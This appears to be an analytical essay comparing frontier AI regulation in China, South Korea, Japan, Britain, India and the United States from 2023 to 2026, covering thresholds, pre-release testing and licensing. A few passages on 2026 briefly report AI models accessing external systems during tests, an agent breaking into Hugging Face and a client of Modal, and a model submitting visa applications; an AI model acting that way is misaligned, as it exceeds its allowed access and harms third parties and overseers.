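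Theories of national style explain these laws less well than the theory of national caution does. Kagan's account predicts that American legislators will write detailed duties and let their allies sue to enforce them. The state laws specify who must file what and by when, but they leave the substance to the companies, and New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits over violations. A system in which companies write their own safety plans and officials mostly read them is closer to Vogel's account of Britain in the 1980s than to his account of America.

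## AI rules in China, South Korea, Japan, the United Kingdom and India

Britain still regulates AI much as Vogel found it regulated factories, through private agreements between officials and companies. In 2024 its government promised a law on frontier models, but it has not yet introduced one. Japan and India have also declined to impose specific duties on frontier developers. South Korea has a binding law with a compute threshold but has put off enforcing it. China requires companies to pass an official check before offering a generative AI service to the public, mainly to control the content the service produces.

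| Country | What trips a duty | Who sets it | What follows | What it takes to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | A public generative AI service that could influence opinion | The internet regulator and other ministries | Security assessment and filing before launch | The company fails the check |
| South Korea | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, state-of-the-art technology and a risk of serious, widespread harm | The legislature, with the number in a government decree | Assess and reduce risks, manage incidents, report to the ministry | A breach of the Act, after an investigation |
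| Japan | Nothing specific to frontier models | No one | Companies must cooperate with government measures | The AI law gives no such power |
| United Kingdom | Nothing specific to frontier models | No one | Testing, if the company agrees | No frontier AI law gives such a power |
| India | Nothing specific to frontier models | Existing regulators, each in its own field | Whatever existing laws require | A breach of some other law |

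### China's check before launch

China has no general AI law. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) lists four sets of binding rules, each for a particular use of AI: recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI services and the labelling of AI-generated content. The first took effect in March 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

China's measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, come closest to precautionary licensing. Article 17 requires a company to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, as almost any public chatbot could. In practice, officials examine the filing and can test the service, and companies wait for acceptance before launching. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, announced that 302 services had completed the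 process by the end of 2024.

Officials can keep a service off the market without showing that it is dangerous, because the company has to show that the service meets the requirements. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) translates China's national standard for these services, which took effect in November 2025. The standard builds on a 2024 document that required companies to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values". At least 90% of the sampled answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

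The pass marks specify how often a model must refuse, which OpenAI's framework did not. They are less strict than they appear because the company whose model is being tested writes the questions.

A model may well have to refuse a question about making a nerve agent. But capability thresholds depend on how much the model would help a novice who got around its refusals, and a refusal test does not measure that. The measures also exempt models that are not offered to the Chinese public, so a laboratory could train a dangerous model and use it internally without filing anything.

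China requires evidence before release that an AI system is safe on political content, but not that it is safe from catastrophic misuse. If a settled administrative culture explained these rules, China would likely treat the two hazards alike. Political structure explains the difference better, since a one-party state has an obvious reason to worry about speech. However, China also requires a certificate before a company may produce a new chemical, so its use of prior approval is not limited to speech.

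### Red lines that bind no one

China has so far relied on advice to address catastrophic risk. Its most influential AI standards body published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025, a year after the first version. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, find that the framework shows growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI, alongside the Communist Party's usual focus on content. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, it makes technical recommendations for each stage of a system's life. A specialist quoted by China Daily presents the framework as a step towards international norms, which suggests the spread of ideas between countries more than a distinct national style.

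In China, official guidance can become binding in practice without a new statute. The content standard is formally voluntary, but companies follow it to get through the filing process. Officials could use a future standard on biological misuse or loss of control in the same way.

The clearest Chinese triggers come from outside the government's rules. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a frontier risk framework with two kinds of threshold. A developer whose model crosses a yellow line, which serves as an early warning, should add safeguards and restrict the model's use. If the model crosses a red line, which marks an intolerable danger, the developer should suspend development or release until it has reduced the risk.

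The laboratory also tested recent models and found none that had crossed a red line. For biological and chemical risks, it could not rule out that most of them had crossed the yellow line. Anthropic and OpenAI had described their own doubts in nearly the same words that spring and summer. These judgments are not independent, because researchers in the two countries read each other's work, but they suggest that Chinese and American specialists treat inconclusive tests similarly. Their governments differ in what they do with the results, and no Chinese developer has to adopt the framework.

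On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The same month, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Neither statement created a duty for developers. Park had called it improbable that China would adopt a general AI law that scholars drafted in 2024, but a law of that kind now looks more likely.

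### South Korea's threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. The safety duty in Article 32 applies only to AI that meets all three of its conditions, according to comments on a draft safety notice by BSA, a software industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft (BSA, 2026). The AI's training must have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, it must apply state-of-the-art technology, and it must pose a risk of widespread and serious effects on life, physical safety or basic rights. The developer must then identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to manage incidents, and send the results to the science ministry.

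The third condition undermines the first, because the developer of a model above 10²⁶ FLOP could still argue that the model poses no serious risk. The EU's law avoids much of this problem by presuming the risk.

The compute threshold is set in a decree, so the government can change it without going back to the legislature, whereas California would need its legislature to change its threshold. In March 2026 the ministry set up a group to review the Act, and BSA expects the group to consider whether compute is still the right measure.

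The draft notice, on which BSA commented in August 2026, covers some points that other compute rules leave open. It would count fine-tuning and data preparation towards the total, but not computation that did little to improve the model. A company that substantially modified someone else's model and so took it over the threshold would take on all the duties. BSA objects that the notice does not define a substantial modification, and that such a company cannot assess risks from training it had no part in. The second objection is reasonable, but if only the original developer had duties, a model could stay outside the law no matter how much other companies added to it.

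Developers would also have to report a safety incident within 24 hours of learning about it, describe their first response within seven days, and explain the causes and outcome within 15 days. BSA wants to limit these reports to concrete harms such as death, serious injury or major property damage, much as California does. It warns that a vaguer definition could lead companies to assess fewer risks so that they have less to report. TSCA gave American chemical companies a similar incentive not to test their chemicals.

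The Act's other duties mostly depend on how people use AI. Its "high-impact" areas include drinking water, nuclear plants, loan decisions and student assessment, according to CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). Unlike the EU's law, the Act bans no uses of AI outright. Campaigners criticised this in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash*.

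### A year without enforcement

The minister may investigate a suspected breach and order the company to stop or correct it. The state would have to prove that the company had failed in a duty, but would not have to prove that its model was dangerous. The highest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). That is a fiftieth of California's maximum and too small to deter a company that can afford 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute.

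The ministry is not using most of these powers for at least the first year. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* says the ministry will generally postpone investigations and fines, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life. The law firm Shin & Kim adds that corrective orders are also on hold. South Korea's statute therefore contains a trigger-based rule, but its enforcement is for now close to that of a demonstrated-harm rule.

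The ministry intended the grace period to have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium", according to IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite*. But the legal duties remain, because the ministry refused to suspend them in December 2025, as Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. A cautious company will prepare for them, since the grace period could end as early as January 2027.

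### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's parliament passed its AI Promotion Act on May 28, 2025. The official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), has chapters on general principles, basic measures, a national plan and a strategic headquarters, but none on penalties. Companies must cooperate with government measures. The state studies cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and can use its findings to guide and advise companies, but the Act does not let officials order a model off the market.

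Japan's Cabinet Office gives two reasons for the country's AI law: Japan lags behind in AI, and many of its citizens are worried about the technology. The first reason influenced the law's content much more than the second.

Voluntary guidance fills some of the gap. Japanese ministries published guidelines for businesses in April 2024, and the government issued more under the new Act in December 2025. Japan also led the Hiroshima process, in which the G7 agreed in October 2023 on 11 guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers.

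The law may restrain Japanese companies more than its text suggests. Japanese officials have long influenced industry through informal advice, which companies tend to follow because they will need the same officials' goodwill later. This could explain why legislators saw little need for fines. Such advice is less likely to work on the American and Chinese developers of the most capable models, who have less to lose by ignoring a Japanese ministry.

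In early 2024 Japan's government signalled a preference for strong regulation, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Japan's AI Promotion Act*. That February, a working group of the governing Liberal Democratic Party outlined a bill under which the state would designate the most advanced foundation models, require safety testing and punish developers that failed to comply. About a year later the government instead chose a less strict law to promote AI.

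### Why two similar countries chose different laws

South Korea's legislature passed an AI law that called for a compute threshold, and five months later Japan's passed one without thresholds or penalties. Judging by culture, these two countries should have had the most similar rules. Both have high uncertainty avoidance scores and ministries used to steering industry, and both were trying to catch up with American and Chinese developers.

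The two laws differ less in practice than on paper. The official list of the Korean Act's articles (KLRI, 2026) includes 17 on developing technology and industry and 10 on ethics and trust. With enforcement on hold, officials in both countries were unlikely to stop a model in 2026 before it had hurt someone. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) describes South Korea's "administrative style" as one of minimal enforcement. Culture might explain the shared restraint, but an explanation that holds only if one ignores the statute is not much help in predicting which rule a country will adopt.

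The interests of domestic developers do not explain why South Korea adopted a compute threshold and Japan did not. The few models publicly estimated to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP were American, so the threshold placed little burden on Korean companies and would have placed as little on Japanese ones. Testing capacity doesn't explain the difference either, because both countries set up AI safety institutes in 2024 and a compute threshold hardly needs one.

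Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* recounts several AI scandals that preceded the law. The scandals could explain its rules on transparency and high-impact uses, but not its threshold for models larger than any that a Korean company was known to have built.

According to Park, the science ministry wanted to pass a law quickly and extend its authority to AI, but it had to win over activist groups and progressive lawmakers who favoured strict safeguards. Following the European model with lighter duties met both needs. After the law passed, the ministry softened it through decrees and guidelines, without asking the legislature for an amendment.

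Timing probably also mattered. South Korea's National Assembly voted on December 26, 2024, when strict laws still looked like the international norm. Park notes that the term "high-impact AI" came from a Canadian bill, which expired eleven days after the vote. The American executive order that used the same 10²⁶ figure lasted until January 20, 2025. Japan voted in May, when neither the bill nor the order was still a model to follow. If Japan had voted a year earlier, it might have passed something like its 2024 draft. South Korea might have passed something much closer to Japan's Act if it had waited a year.

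American pressure is harder to assess. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from a Washington think tank, urged the legislature to remove "blunt regulatory triggers", and BSA asked the ministry to postpone its safety notice. Vice President JD Vance had criticised Europe's approach as excessive in February 2025. But Seoul also had its own reasons to soften the law. South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee (2026) plans to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers through home-grown models and regulatory reform. Companies lobbying against the rules and officials promoting the industry wanted much the same thing, so the outcome doesn't show which had more influence.

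South Korea's science ministry both regulates and promotes AI, as Britain's agriculture ministry did with beef before the BSE crisis. In May 2026 it proposed changes to the decree that would help AI products win government contracts, according to Shin & Kim (2026). Because the ministry also promotes AI, it has a standing reason to extend the grace period.

### Britain's missing bill

Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Rough (2026) notes in the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* that the new government made a similar commitment that July but has not introduced the legislation. The government did obtain a power to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but had not used it by October 2026.

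The UK's original AI bill would have required companies to submit large language models to the AI Security Institute for testing. According to Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*, ministers put it off in 2025 in favour of a broader bill that would also cover copyright, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. The government's programme for the 2026 session contained no AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). That September, more than 70 members of Parliament asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence, and the government declined (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

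Britain relies on its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the first state body of its kind. The institute tests models before and after release, but only with the developer's agreement. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the AI minister asked companies to follow an if-then commitment: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

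Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found this inadequate in November 2026. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), identifies ten gaps, including the lack of defined risk thresholds, of a legal right to examine models, and of any power to restrict or halt a release. The institute cannot require access to a model or make a company act if the two disagree about the model's safety. Members of Parliament had raised concerns in 2024 that some developers were not giving the institute access, according to WiredGov.

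A lack of technical capacity is probably not the main obstacle to enforceable capability thresholds. Britain has some of the most experienced state evaluators in the world, but it has no such thresholds, and after three years its evaluators still have no power to act on what they find.

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave a different reason in December 2026. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports his view that most frontier development takes place in the United States and China, so a British law could do little to restrain it and might deprive Britain of access to the models. The worry is plausible for a medium-sized market, but leading developers already let the institute test their models voluntarily, and they seem unlikely to leave Britain merely because the same tests became compulsory. They would have more reason to leave if a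 bad result could block a release, but that power is also what would make the tests worth requiring.

The day before Reynolds spoke, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, called for independent researchers to get access to advanced models before release, comparing this with safety assessments in aviation and pharmaceuticals. Two senior figures in the same state thus disagreed about who should bear the burden of proof, despite sharing an administrative culture.

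Britain, however, offers the best evidence so far that culture shapes the form of regulation. It relies on expert officials, private discussion and company consent, as Vogel's 1986 book would have predicted, and this approach has lasted through departure from the EU, a change of governing party and a change of prime minister. The main competing explanation is Britain's dependence on foreign developers, which has also continued throughout.

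As part of its work on a cyber security bill, the government is considering a process rule for how companies might identify and report near misses involving AI. Such a rule could cover events like the Hugging Face break-in, which the American state laws probably would not cover.

### India's reliance on existing law

India's government published its AI governance guidelines in November 2025. Park quotes their conclusion that a separate AI law is "not needed given the current assessment of risks". Each sector's regulator would enforce existing laws on data protection, consumer protection and crime. The phrase "current assessment" leaves room for a later AI law, but developers cannot tell from it what evidence would persuade the government to adopt one.

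India briefly tried a much stricter approach. On March 1, 2024, its technology ministry told online platforms to get government permission before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Entrepreneurs protested, and two weeks later the same officials, working under the same courts, replaced the requirement with advice.

India's AI guidelines favour responsible innovation over "cautionary restraint", other things being equal. The Supreme Court took a more cautious approach to environmental harm in 1996, when it held in a case about tannery pollution that the precautionary principle was part of Indian law and that developers had to show that their activities were environmentally benign. A researcher who judged India's administrative culture by that ruling would have wrongly expected early duties on AI developers.

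India's approach closely resembles Britain's. In its 2023 policy paper, which Park also quotes, the British government promised to regulate "based on the outcomes AI is likely to generate in particular applications", and the Indian guidelines are likewise meant to govern applications rather than the underlying technology. India inherited much of its legal and administrative system from Britain, so a common tradition could explain the similarity. But Park finds comparable approaches in Switzerland and Japan, which did not inherit their systems from Britain.

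### Retreats at the same time

India, Japan and Britain all backed away from stricter plans between March 2024 and the end of 2025, and South Korea postponed enforcement of the law it had just passed. Administrative habits do not usually change in four countries at once, so something else must explain the timing. The change of government in Washington in January 2025 could explain the shifts in Japan, Britain and South Korea, but it came too late to explain India's. Fear of falling behind in AI could explain all four, though governments had that fear before 2024.

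China has by far the most successful AI industry of the five countries and the strictest rules before launch, which contradicts the simple version of the theory that governments protect their own developers. The other four require less of developers, even though they have less to lose if frontier development slows. Reynolds's argument suggests why. A country that imports its most capable models may worry more about losing access to them than about the cost of regulation to its own companies, while China can count on its own developers to stay.

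## United States federal policy from 2023 to 2026: a test within one country

Between 2023 and 2026, federal AI policy in the United States moved first towards fewer duties for developers, and then towards closer control over which models they could release. Meanwhile the country kept the same constitution, mostly the same judges and civil servants, and the same leading AI companies. Administrative culture hardly changes in three years, so something else must have caused most of the policy change.

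One clear exception can refute the claim that culture determines which rule a government chooses, but it can't measure how much culture matters in general. This case is also weak evidence for any other cause, because several things changed at about the same time. Culture may have changed somewhat too. The Supreme Court reduced agencies' freedom to interpret statutes in 2024, and the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the second Trump administration cut the staff of CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, by a third. But those changes should have weakened federal regulation, so they can't explain why the government tightened its control in 2026.

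### Biden's order and its repeal

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation, to make developers report to the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They also had to report how they protected its weights and what their safety tests had found. This was a disclosure rule with a compute threshold, since developers did not need permission to release a model.

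Donald Trump had promised to repeal the order, and did so on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. The repeal ended the companies' duty to report. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, was mainly about removing regulation, building data centres and exporting American AI. But the administration kept the government's testers, and in the plan it asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's renamed AI safety institute, to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

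Republicans also tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a ban of that length "too blunt". The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. State legislators of both parties had no plans to stop passing such laws, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

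Party control explains the repeal well. By January 2025, nobody had found evidence that frontier models had become safer, and Trump had announced before he took office that he intended the repeal.

### Mythos and the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only a handful of partners access to Mythos, its model with unusual hacking skill, through a programme called Project Glasswing. In early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

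The White House then drafted an order with a 90-day government review. Trump withdrew the draft in May because he thought it would stifle innovation. The Brennan Center cites media reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser in March, was instrumental in the delay. Sacks dropped his opposition once the White House cut the review to 30 days.

Trump signed the shorter version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the following process:

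- The National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic spying and code-breaking, works with other agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities.
- The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
- A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
- If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials.

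The order adds that nothing in this process authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The 30-day period runs before a model's release to partners, not before its public release. The order doesn't cover what happens if officials and the developer still disagree when the period ends.

Biden had used a public compute threshold, and Trump chose a secret capability threshold. Secrecy makes the tests harder to game and avoids telling attackers what models can do. But companies can't plan for a threshold they don't know, and Karnofsky had claimed planning as one of the main benefits of if-then commitments.

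### Eighteen days in June

On June 12 the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users, presumably because it couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign. According to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), officials and the company disagreed over whether Fable 5 was safe to deploy. The Brennan Center says another company had apparently warned the department about a loophole in the models' restrictions on finding software vulnerabilities. The concern was that foreign adversaries could exploit the loophole, not that any had already done so.

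That is far less evidence than OSHA needed under the benzene opinion. The Commerce Department could act within days because it used its power over exports of sensitive technology, and Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the usual rules on public comment and judicial review. A single national attitude to evidence can't easily explain why the United States requires strong proof to regulate workplace chemicals but very little to control exports.

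The department lifted the restrictions on June 30. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile and argues that it undermines AI governance worldwide.

By then OpenAI had also dropped its plan to open its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on June 26. At the government's request, it released them only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. Sacks objected too, warning that the administration was abandoning its own strategy of winning the AI race through innovation (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

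On July 17, CNBC reported that the government was also deciding which organisations got early access to new models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made those decisions themselves, through similar programmes called Glasswing and Daybreak. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, writes that both companies now needed government approval for their partner lists, under a programme called Gold Eagle.

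In August, the administration completed the voluntary framework that the June order called for, but did not publish it. On September 9, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). CBS News reported the next day that it was still secret.

### Whether this is licensing

Conner (2026) calls these arrangements a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, published in the online journal Lawfare. He makes the case at length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, the liberal think tank where he works. No single step created a licence, he argues, but together they let the government set standards for new models, choose their early users and decide when the public gets them. The June directive gave the later requests their force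 because OpenAI, even if it agreed voluntarily, had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

Commentators with different politics reached the same conclusion. FAI, a think tank that had generally been friendlier to the administration, describes the system as involuntary licensing in *What Should Be Done* (2026). It mainly objects that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval.

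The White House maintains that participation is voluntary, and one of its officials told CNBC that it does not approve private companies' AI releases. The wording of the June order supports this. Just Security also points out that Trump could not lawfully have created a licensing scheme in that order without relying on a statute, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt.

The denial seems accurate about the law but not about what happened to GPT-5.6. OpenAI was ready to launch, waited 12 days and went ahead once officials agreed, which is how a licence works. Fable 5 is a weaker example, because the government intervened after its release, so the directive was closer to a product recall. Two launches within a month are little evidence of a system, and because the framework is secret, it is hard to tell which later releases needed approval. Even so, a company that could lose all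 its foreign customers overnight has little reason to test whether a request is optional.

Under the framework, the burden of proof has moved to the developer, but the standard of proof is unknown. An ordinary licensing scheme tells applicants what they must prove and usually lets them appeal. Conner's open questions about the framework include which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests American models.

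### The accord and its deadlines

During the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had accessed external systems during tests. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) adds that the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face reportedly also compromised a client of the company Modal. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump now prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

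Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including whether they hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that those controls work, an outside auditor should check them again, and an independent committee of the board should oversee the results. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that it leaves room for later laws.

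The accord sets process rules without a trigger. Its controls apply regardless of what a model can do, and none specifies a test result that should stop a release. Such rules are useful mainly for the evidence they produce, which will help here only if someone outside the companies can see it.

On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to put the accord into practice. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. According to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), the task force's first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test. The task force told companies to report such incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

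The White House AI task force adopted its charter on October 15, which gives it until about mid-February 2027 to finish its work. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force also commissioned a study of risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of models. Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

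On December 3 the task force and the six companies agreed on dates. By December 31, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and will aim to hold the first board review. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet every date without anyone having judged whether its models are safe.

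### What it would take to block a model

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, but by December 2026 it had several serious proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. Anthropic had been circulating a weaker draft, which Politico published on October 16. The proposals differ greatly in how much the government would have to show.

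| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What would keep a model off the market |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff | The developer has not obtained approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft by two Democrats and one Republican in the House | The model fails federal safety standards, or the Commerce Secretary finds it unacceptably dangerous |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | In House committees since July 23 | The Commerce Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk |
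| Anthropic's draft | Leaked, not introduced | The government shows a court an imminent catastrophic risk |

MONITOR is precautionary licensing. Independent organisations would evaluate models, and officials could keep an unapproved model off the market without having to prove anything.

Under SAFE, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies use them, even internally. The bill would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, which none of the state laws attempts. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other provisions would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem.

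The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) began with three sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It would make developers register, publish a safety framework and submit to yearly audits. According to PolicyRisk, a company that defied an emergency order could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million and criminal charges. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill without formal support from Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced it. Her version would still let the government block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards.

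The model discussed earlier, with a 15.5% chance of being dangerous, would stay off the market under MONITOR until its developer won approval. Under SAFE, the secretary could reasonably find a 15.5% chance of a $50 billion catastrophe unacceptable. The July version of FRONTIER and Anthropic's draft both depend on the word "imminent". That word fits biological weapons poorly, since someone would probably need months to make one with the model's help. It suits cyberattacks better, because attackers could use a capable model on the day of its release.

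FRONTIER would also let the secretary suspend a model first and defend the decision later, whereas under Anthropic's draft the model would stay available while officials tried to persuade a judge. If the draft's rule had applied in June, the Commerce Department might have struggled to get Fable 5 withdrawn over a possible loophole. Anthropic had just lost its two best models for 18 days, so it had an obvious interest in requiring a judge's approval, though judicial review also protects companies from political retaliation. The Next Web reported that the draft would override some state laws, and that Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording because it was "not precise enough".

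Support for overriding state laws appears to have weakened. After the ten-year ban failed, Obernolte and Trahan proposed a three-year freeze in a draft of June 4, 2026 (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). The draft was stricter than state laws in one respect, because an event could count as a reportable safety incident without causing actual harm (FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state laws.

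All pending bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, but Trump has resisted new AI safety rules and could veto a bill.

### Which causes fit the record

A visible new capability is the best explanation for the change in 2026. The government began to intervene within weeks after Mythos was announced, under the same president who had repealed Biden's order. Mythos was alarming because of its hacking ability, and the June order measures only cyber capabilities. Companies had been unable to rule out biological dangers since 2025, but those doubts had not led to any comparable federal order.

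The contrast with biology suggests that the administration wanted to see a capability plainly demonstrated before it acted, but did not need to see an attack. Officials can watch a model find flaws in software, whereas the best trial of novices in a biology laboratory ended without a clear answer. The administration therefore tolerated more uncertainty than its speeches against regulation suggested, but not enough to act on the kind of ambiguous results that the companies acted on in 2025.

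The habits of security agencies explain the form of the policy better than its timing. The NSA's director sets the threshold, the director of national intelligence chairs the task force, and the framework is secret, as one would expect from people who normally handle classified threats. Biden's order also rested on a national security law, but its threshold was public. The difference may be due to which agencies were put in charge. If so, administrative culture affected the policy, but it was the culture of particular agencies, and the president chooses which agencies to use.

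Elections explain the repeal in 2025 but not the change in policy in April 2026, when nobody new had taken office. The accord came five weeks before the midterm elections, so Trump may have wanted to reassure voters. However, Basu describes it as a response to the series of safety failures, and the test incidents would have required some reaction in any year.

Companies and investors clearly influenced the details. Sacks's opposition seems to have cut the review period from 90 days to 30, and the accord adds little to what leading developers had already promised elsewhere. But industry could not prevent the restrictions on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6. Companies can deal with a published reporting duty more easily than an unexplained telephone call, and PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that by late June some in the industry were wishing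 for a return to Biden-style regulation.

Personal hostility is another possible cause. The Pentagon had been in dispute with Anthropic since February over limits on military use of its models. The Brennan Center notes that this raised questions about the June directive, although allies of the administration denied a connection. OpenAI had no such dispute but still had to delay its launch two weeks after the directive. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concludes from this that the government was not singling Anthropic out. The dispute might still explain why Anthropic received an order and OpenAI received a request.

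### Voluntary in form

The habit of seeking informal promises from companies survived both changes. In July 2023 Biden persuaded seven companies to promise safety tests before release, and in September 2026 Trump persuaded six companies to promise audits. Neither president obtained a statute from Congress. Trump's order uses the word "voluntary" for arrangements that the companies could hardly refuse. If culture shapes how a country regulates but not how strictly, one would expect a preference for informal promises to last through a change of party.

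A private understanding between officials and a few large companies is much more like the British style of regulation Vogel described, although the Commerce Department relied on a threat rather than the trust that British officials relied on. It does not match the American style that Vogel and Kagan described.

Political structure offers a simpler explanation. Without a statute, a president can't impose a general licensing rule, so he asks companies for promises and uses powers he already has, such as export controls. Kagan's theory might also predict this, because officials who expect a lawsuit over any formal rule have a reason to make a request instead. A company that agrees to a request has little to challenge in court. Strict judicial standards may then push the government towards informal pressure, where nobody checks its evidence.

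A new law would help separate cultural explanations from structural ones. If Congress gave the Commerce Department clear power to block models and officials kept making private requests, that would be much better evidence of a cultural habit than the record from 2023 to 2026.
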